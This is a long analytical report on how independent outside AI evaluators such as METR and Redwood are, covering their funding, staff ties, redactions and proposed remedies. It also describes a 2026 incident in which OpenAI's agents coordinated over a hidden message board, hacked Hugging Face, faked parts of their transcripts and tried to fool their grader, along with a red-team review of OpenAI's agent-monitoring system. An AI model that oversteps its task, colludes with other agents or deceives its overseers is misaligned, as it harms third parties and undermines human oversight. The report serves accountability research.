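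AI company employees' money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Effective altruism drew people into AI safety, and some of them became rich working at AI companies. Some now give to organisations that the movement favours, including evaluators. METR's ban covers gifts that a frontier company's employee makes to METR or steers towards it. As worded, it may not cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR. METR takes money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It would be sensible to also exclude frontier employees' money from what these funds pass on to METR, if the funds can keep it separate.

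Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's list of supporters ends with "many others". *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to certain staff. An organisation that asks the public to rely on its judgement has a stronger reason than most to name its donors, though charities often protect those who want to remain anonymous.

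### Colleagues, friends and a shared office

Others at METR besides Beth Barnes used to work for developers. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, Joe Benton recently joined from Anthropic, and Josh Engels came from DeepMind. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from evaluators to developers, and critics mention an Apollo employee who left for Google DeepMind.

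The critics worry that an organisation full of former AI company staff will share the companies' blind spots and test for the same things. They also worry that its staff will want their work to look reasonable to friends who are still at those companies, and that anyone who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to annoy it now. The critics say they are not accusing any of these people of dishonesty.

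Defenders reply that such ties are to be expected in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and previously worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Financial regulators also hire from banks, because bankers know how banks hide things. Some add that critics should point to something an evaluator did wrong rather than to people's past employers.

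A past job at a lab and the hope of a future one are quite different sources of bias. Someone who has left OpenAI knows where its records are and which questions staff would rather not answer. Barnes openly criticized the company while she worked there. If former employees still hold shares, the evaluator can keep them off the relevant project, as Apollo does. A hope of future employment is hard to manage because the evaluator may not know about it. Moves from evaluators to labs therefore deserve more attention than moves from labs to evaluators. Critics mostly list the second kind, perhaps because evaluators publish who works for them but not where people go next.

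METR has also disclosed personal connections. At the time of the evaluation that NPR cites, it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Some of the people involved had "close personal relationships" with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which it says balances "required skills and potential bias". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

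Critics have also traced older friendships. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* recounts that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

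One commenter who broadly agreed with the critics still dismissed their point about a house shared many years ago as innuendo. Another, defending evaluators, noted that people can disagree with their housemates and say so publicly. Critics reply that evidence needn't be conclusive to count, and that people who choose to live and work together are more likely than strangers to think alike. That is true, but a house shared long ago is weak evidence about any particular METR report. A current close relationship between an evaluator and someone whose work she is assessing is stronger evidence, and METR's disclosures would be more useful if they specified the kind of relationship and what METR did about it.

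These friendships can also help an evaluator, because staff may tell a friend about a problem their employer would rather not disclose. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, an evaluator who knew nobody at OpenAI would depend even more on what the company chose to share officially.

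### What an evaluator leaves out

Influence would matter most if it changed what an evaluator published or left out. A reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented under METR's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator," and that METR held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. The second point goes slightly further than what METR wrote. METR said it held the claims back because they were hard to defend and not very relevant, though it said this in a passage about how relationships had affected its judgement.

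METR makes a similar admission in its report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work, and it commented on the draft. METR says it then corrected mistakes and edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". While drafting and negotiating redactions, METR was aware that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and it says this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

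Such caution need not be selfish. Suppose an evaluator has unlimited money, no friends in the industry and no interest in its own survival, and wants only to inform the public about dangerous incidents. Leaving out a harsh paragraph about one incident may still be its best decision if publishing it would make the company hide the next three. But readers still don't see the paragraph. Even the evaluator may not be sure whether it omitted the paragraph for readers' benefit or its own, so readers can't tell either.

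More money and stricter hiring rules would not help that evaluator. It could write freely only if the companies had to give investigators access after the next incident, however critical the last report was. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictive terms, and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board is the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and an airline cannot keep it away from a crash because of an earlier report.

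METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. Most of the evidence against its independence comes from its own footnotes and website, and an organisation intent on deceiving people would have disclosed less. Disclosure helps readers decide how cautiously to read a report, but it doesn't show what METR would have written if it were more independent.

### Are evaluators under contract second parties?

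These critics say that evaluators are not independent. None of them calls METR or Redwood a "second party", but the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which reserves the name "third party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the company, suggests an argument for doing so:

1. An auditor who has a contract with the company it audits is not a third party.
2. METR and Redwood work under contracts with developers.
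3. An outside auditor who is not a third party is a second party.
4. Therefore METR and Redwood are second parties.

Premise 1 is a matter of definition, and it conflicts with the ISO/IEC vocabulary, where the criterion is control. The case for accepting it anyway is that a contract is easy to see and often brings influence. For example, METR's agreements with Anthropic for three of its reviews in 2026 included a veto on publication. But a contract can also protect an evaluator, as METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions did in the November review. Without an agreement, METR would have had no such right and probably no documents to review. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a contract allows each side to do than whether one exists.

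Premise 2 is true of only some projects. It holds for the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI agreed terms with both METR and Redwood beforehand. It doesn't hold when METR measures a model that anyone can buy, or when Redwood publishes research on safeguards using open models. The argument therefore shows at most that METR and Redwood are second parties for part of their work. A company in another industry can likewise be a consultant on one building and an independent inspector of another, provided it keeps the two roles separate.

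Premise 3 has a gap. *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines second parties as contractors, a word that normally means people who do a job for a client, usually for money. METR signs agreements, so it does not meet the requirement that a third party be free of contracts. But it takes no fee and says that it chooses its own research methods, so it is not obviously a contractor either. The paper's categories were meant for paid auditors and independent journalists, and an unpaid evaluator with a confidentiality agreement fits neither description. Apollo, which asks for a market-rate fee, fits the second-party category much better.

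A stronger argument for calling METR a second party uses the ISO/IEC definition, under which a second party has a "user interest" in the product. METR uses developers' models for its own engineering and gave much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, which arguably makes it a user. But a buyer who inspects a supplier normally wants to find defects, so, apart from the free credits, this interest would make METR stricter. And if ordinary use disqualified an evaluator, hardly any competent third parties would be left, because people who study AI systems for a living also use them.

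So the argument doesn't succeed as it stands, though premise 1 can still support the weaker conclusion that METR is not a third party when it works under contract. Calling METR a second party would also tell readers less than the terms of its agreements do, because the terms can show specific reasons for concern, such as a developer having a veto.

### Auditors in Gujarat and at Enron

Researchers have studied what happens in other industries when a company picks its own auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of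 Polluting Firms*.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then returned unannounced to some of the plants and repeated the measurements at the same chimneys and drains. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with these re-checks also earned more.

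Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The re-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they were more honest when the plant wasn't paying them. This suggests that the false reports came from the old payment arrangement, not simply from dishonest auditors in Gujarat.

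The experiment changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, so its results don't show how much each contributed or whether adopting only one would work.

The commenter who described the confiding sibling also brought up the energy company Enron, a less rigorous but better-known example. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. Enron had hidden huge debts and collapsed in late 2001, and Andersen broke up the following year.

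Andersen could easily have survived losing Enron as a client, since Enron supplied less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account had a great deal to lose. This is a reason to be careful with Redwood's reassurance that it would survive if developers shut it out, because the particular people who write its reports could still depend heavily on access.

Paying evaluators from a central pool would change little for METR, which doesn't charge developers. It would matter more for Apollo and for consultancies such as Accenture, which also helps to sell Anthropic's products to businesses. Random assignment applies better to evaluators who take no fee. In Gujarat, it meant that auditors no longer had to please one plant to get work from the next. If access to models were assigned, evaluators also wouldn't need to please a developer to see its next model.

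Re-checks are harder to copy. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same smoke again, and a second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model. If it reran one test in five, an evaluator who had fudged ten results would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8^10). But there is no sign that METR or Redwood fudges results. The evidence concerns omitted claims, softened wording and accepted redactions, and rerunning tests would find none of these. To find them, a second team would have to read the private draft and ask why the published version was different.

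The law also required the plants to admit an auditor. If plants in Gujarat had been free to refuse the auditor randomly assigned to them, the most polluting ones would probably have refused, and the readings from the rest would have looked very good.

### Remedies

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but has said that money for evaluation should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, developers might each contribute according to their size, and someone else would distribute the money. This would address the worry about repeat business, at least for evaluators who charge. The pool could also pay for computing at normal prices, so that METR wouldn't need free credits. But if the developers appoint the pool's managers, an evaluator would have to please several developers at once, which might be worse.

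If a third body assigned evaluators, developers could not choose a friendly one. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. They are not interchangeable, since a biosecurity group can't take over a review of how well a company monitors its agents. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. For some jobs, a random draw might include only two or three evaluators. Assignment would still help a little, because an evaluator would know that a developer couldn't replace it at will.

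A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from taking a job at a developer they had just assessed. Congress set a similar rule after Enron, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked for the firm on that audit during the previous year. For AI, a year might be enough to discourage a researcher from writing a favorable risk assessment in the hope of being hired by the developer. The rule would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive, and METR already struggles to hire. A reasonable compromise would apply it only to people who lead an assessment or negotiate its redactions. People hired from developers could start immediately but not work on their former employer's models for a while.

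The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress evidently thought that someone should watch the auditors anyway. Freedman wants governments to license AI evaluators for a similar reason. He fears that without oversight, evaluators could come to rely on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

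| Remedy | What it would do for an unpaid evaluator such as METR | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Replace free computing credits and reduce reliance on particular donors | The developer's control over unreleased models |
| Assignment by a third body | Stop a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time | Refusal of access, unless a law forbids it |
| Cooling-off periods | Weaken the incentive to please a future employer | Friendships, shared offices and donors |
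| An overseer of evaluators | Let someone compare private drafts with published reports | The overseer's own ties, and developers' willingness to share |

An overseer looks most useful for the problem METR itself describes, because it could read what METR left out and judge whether the reasons were good. It would need legal access to the private reports; otherwise developers would have another reason to withhold information from the evaluator. It would also need staff who understand frontier AI and have no connection to the companies. Bloomfield's remark about careers that cross applies to them too.

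## July and August 2026: METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI on two projects at once. They investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out, and they tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents. They could publish far more about the first project than the second.

On 7 July OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*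 (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### How two days became six

OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) announced "a third-party assessment of the model behavior" that would inform its own report, and said the evaluators would publish their terms, scope and findings. Platformer called this a voluntary step.

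Three people carried out the investigation. METR lists Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as its own staff and Ryan Greenblatt as a Redwood employee "contracting with METR". The version of METR's report on Redwood's website introduces Greenblatt as Redwood's Chief Scientist and doesn't mention the contract in its opening. Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes the investigation look more like a collaboration between two separate organisations than it was. OpenAI paid none of the three, though it supplied the free computing.

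The original plan was two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was and had barely had time to look at what they had received last.

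OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and during this visit they worked out a way to estimate how much they were missing. They picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they couldn't find it, they were probably missing that agent or part of its record. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could match only three to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

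OpenAI supplied the fuller transcripts on the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. There were 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board, and they brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data. If only 95% of all messages had come from agents in the data, the chance of matching at least 99 would have been about 4%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that they covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

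OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not rule out deception. But to hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove that agent's transcript and messages, and probably other agents' references to it. The check was much better at catching accidental omissions, which were also more likely than deception because OpenAI was still trying to work out what had happened.

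The extra days changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one directing hundreds of others. They also learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts.

On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for the fuller data but marked it optional, saying it was happy to continue with what it had as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would take substantial time. It changed course after the second draft said that the investigators had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. METR attributes the change to OpenAI's willingness to share. OpenAI may also have preferred not to have that sentence published. If so, METR's freedom to describe what it lacked was more useful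 than any formal right to data.

### Analysts that had taken part in the attack

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million, a person reading 300 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 27 years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which managed large teams of other agents. OpenAI raised the usage limit tenfold over the three visits, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off the filters that would have blocked discussion of hacking. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

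Some of Sol's analysis was wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but say they often had to defer to Sol. Because other copies of Sol had joined the attack, the investigators could not rule out that Sol was lying to them, though they saw no sign that it was.

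A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. Others asked whether OpenAI's terms had ruled out using another company's model. The report doesn't settle this. OpenAI would understandably have refused to send its transcripts to Anthropic's servers, but it could have run a model with public weights on its own machines. If the investigators had given such a model even 50 transcripts and compared its findings with Sol's, they would have had some evidence of how far any bias in the agents' favour had affected Sol's results.

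### What they found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

The investigators' conclusion about the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's first public account. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get the answers. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers before they attacked, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring or get its source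 code, and roughly 30% were looking for solutions or for other agents' records. OpenAI's August post likewise says that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If agents break into companies to steal answers, the obvious precaution is to keep answers off the internet. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers from trying to fool the grader.

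### What METR had proposed the day before

On 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder summarises it in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep a systematic record of cases in which agents acted against human intentions, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review those investigations in depth. METR had documented 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report two months earlier.

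Under the proposal, investigators would examine which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

Six of the seven questions in OpenAI's agreement resembled questions from the first group. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. That was reasonable to ask, though a "yes" would also shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

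The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or what else the agents would have been willing to do. OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope.

| | METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | All those involved, including in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
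| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the messages from the main board, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth |
| Training data | Automated searches for similar incidents, and ideally experiments that remove parts of the data | None |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, plus drafting |

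The most serious gap is that METR couldn't use the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating a model that had just helped hack another company was a sensible first reaction, but finding out how it would behave in a slightly different situation requires running it. OpenAI could presumably have done that later on a sealed machine with outsiders present.

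As a result, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the causes. OpenAI says that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. It believes that the agents' habit of messaging one another grew out of training in which it wanted them to collaborate. One researcher suggested something similar to the investigators, who noted it but could not pursue it. They also didn't check any of the claims in OpenAI's report. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI clearly benefits if the cause is one it has already identified and can fix.

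OpenAI also set a narrow period, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but they exclude the message boards that agents had been using in training since May. They also exclude the following week, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

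In a letter to the company on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data on only a single week. METR's account mostly supports the claim about the data. The official period was 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR describes the terms as an agreement, although OpenAI defined the dates and could have declined to let anyone in. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

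METR's proposal does allow for narrower first investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and this was a good one. But there is a risk that a company will present such an investigation as more than that. On 31 August, OpenAI answered Representative Casar's questions about several security incidents by citing the METR and Redwood assessment, among other documents. His office replied that the response was insufficient and that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. The assessment could not have shown whether OpenAI's security was adequate, because it studied how agents behaved in one attack and OpenAI had excluded the security question from its scope.

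### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI commented on the evaluators' drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The evaluators' work informed OpenAI's own report, but they did not see it before publication. Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the evaluators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

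Many of the redactions protected details of how OpenAI builds and runs its models. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, along with figures for how much work each agent could do before its run ended. The redactions also changed the agents' names. One agent had put the size of its remaining budget in its name, so it appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]". OpenAI also cut part of the description of the method the investigators used to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts.

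The restriction on quotations was probably worse for readers. The private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out at least one extract because they were not sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. Much of the report is about what agents intended, and readers need an agent's exact words to judge whether it was hesitating or just being careful.

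According to the report's first page, OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except those the report notes. Readers therefore know roughly where the important cuts are, but the report doesn't mark the changes METR made to emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

As an invented example, suppose a draft says "the agent lied to Hugging Face" and the final version says "the agent gave an inaccurate description". OpenAI would have redacted nothing, both sentences would be true, and the statement on the first page would still be accurate. But readers would get a milder impression and wouldn't know a stronger version had existed.

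The investigators admitted that they worried about deterring future invitations. That worry could lead them to word their findings in OpenAI's favor, even if OpenAI didn't pay or threaten anyone. METR's refusal of fees protects it from developers who want to buy a conclusion, but doesn't remove the pressure to keep being invited.

A developer's comments could do less harm if they were limited to factual errors and confidential information, much as Anthropic's were in October 2025. Alternatively, the evaluators could publish a list of the changes a developer requested, with confidential details removed. OpenAI could then still ask for changes in tone, but readers would know what it had requested.

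One LessWrong commenter called the report limited but much better than having only the company's version, which seems about right. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and disclosed that they had never been able to query the main model. Another commenter went too far in concluding that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

METR thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and for its researchers' time during an unusually busy period, and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Some of this praise is clearly deserved, because OpenAI let the outsiders in while its own understanding of the attack was still changing, and gave them much more than it had first planned to. It is harder to say whether the precedent is excellent. Readers can't give METR's statement much weight, because OpenAI commented on the tone of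 the report that contains it.

### The monitoring exercise

The other project began on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack, and ended on 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to detect agents acting against the company's intentions. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. The evaluators announced the results on 22 October, more than ten weeks after they finished, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had published ten days after their last visit.

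*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on the premises and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

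OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. This term is much worse for readers than anything in the Hugging Face agreement. If the researchers had been free to report redactions, readers could have taken their not mentioning any as evidence that there were none. Readers can't infer that under this term, because a heavily cut summary could look the same as an untouched one.

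Keeping the full report private made sense because a detailed description of holes in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it, conceivably including an AI agent that found the description online. But the sentence "OpenAI removed two passages" wouldn't help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, reports that they also said the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the system.

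METR's July proposal was for investigations after an incident, so it didn't apply to the exercise. The exercise gave evaluators more access than the Hugging Face investigation, whose members had to ask OpenAI for each set of data and never saw its systems directly. It also examined how well OpenAI's safeguards work, a subject OpenAI had excluded from that investigation. The two projects differed most in how findings were shared, which METR says its proposal also covers. The evaluators published 91 pages from the investigation on what the agents had done, but they shared most of what they learned about OpenAI's defences in the exercise only with OpenAI.

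OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards and will shape later work with outside evaluators. It told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their results apply to a version that no longer exists. Someone would have to try the same attacks on the new version to find out whether the patches work.

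## September to November 2026: evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came for one project and left when it ended. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let evaluators into the company permanently, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that day that he would do the same. By mid-November both companies had agreements with outside teams, though the terms were quite different.

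### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei made his promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies should increase the capabilities of AI models more slowly. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and finally democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step doesn't slow anything down.

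According to Infobae, Amodei wanted evaluators to have a desk, a badge, a company laptop and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could talk to staff directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

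According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess its training processes and finished models to judge whether its AI behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts".

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. METR had encountered this problem in May, when it learned that Anthropic had counted an employee's missing survey answer as a "no", which nobody could have found out from the risk report alone.

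Amodei also thought that permanent evaluators would make it easier for companies to set common standards, because each could verify what the others were doing. A company that slows down wants to know that its competitors are slowing down too, and evaluators who come for six weeks could confirm that only for those six weeks.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments.

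Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. It also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That is normal for a commissioned test, but it fits badly with employee-level access, since OpenAI's own researchers don't negotiate a new agreement whenever they want to investigate something else.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker than either promise. The companies that signed it agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", one of four safety measures on a single page. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, and the auditor clause doesn't require companies to let evaluators into their offices. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June would arguably have satisfied the clause, although METR (2026) disclosed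 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about that test.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

In September evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Reuters lists three of its demands: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports a fourth, that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

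The summer's work at OpenAI shows why evaluators would want the first two rules. METR and Redwood had edited the tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, and they had lacked most of the data for most of that investigation. The rule about commercial business addresses the problem Arthur Andersen had at Enron, where an honest audit could have cost the firm its consulting income. Retaliation could mean that a company shuts out an evaluator after a bad report, or that it punishes an employee for talking to an evaluator. A few weeks later, two former OpenAI researchers said that something like the second kind had happened to them.

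Anthropic later published four conditions of its own, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises. Evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a test is misleading because a model is only pretending to be aligned. These conditions overlap a good deal with the letter's, except that Anthropic lists expertise and the letter lists protection from retaliation.

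METR made further proposals on 14 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### The dispute over publication

Developers were used to having a say in what evaluators published. Ten days after Amodei's essay, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that METR did the work unpaid, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

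In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the parties had also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

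This fear is reasonable because METR works with several competing developers, and knowledge gathered from all of them would be worth stealing. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

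But having staff watch evaluators is a poor remedy. It would not stop a hacker, and an engineer who knows about a skipped safety check is unlikely to mention it in front of a colleague from the legal department. Limiting people to one company at a time makes more sense, though it would be expensive for organisations as small as METR.

A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, for example, relied on a computation estimate that METR could not publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

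Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but here the effect depends on who decides what is confidential. If everything an evaluator learns inside the company counts, the company can withhold consent for individual facts until the report contains little besides its conclusion, even if it has no veto over the report itself.

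Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October, and one person familiar with them later told Reuters that the company had become more open. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that with new evaluators it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

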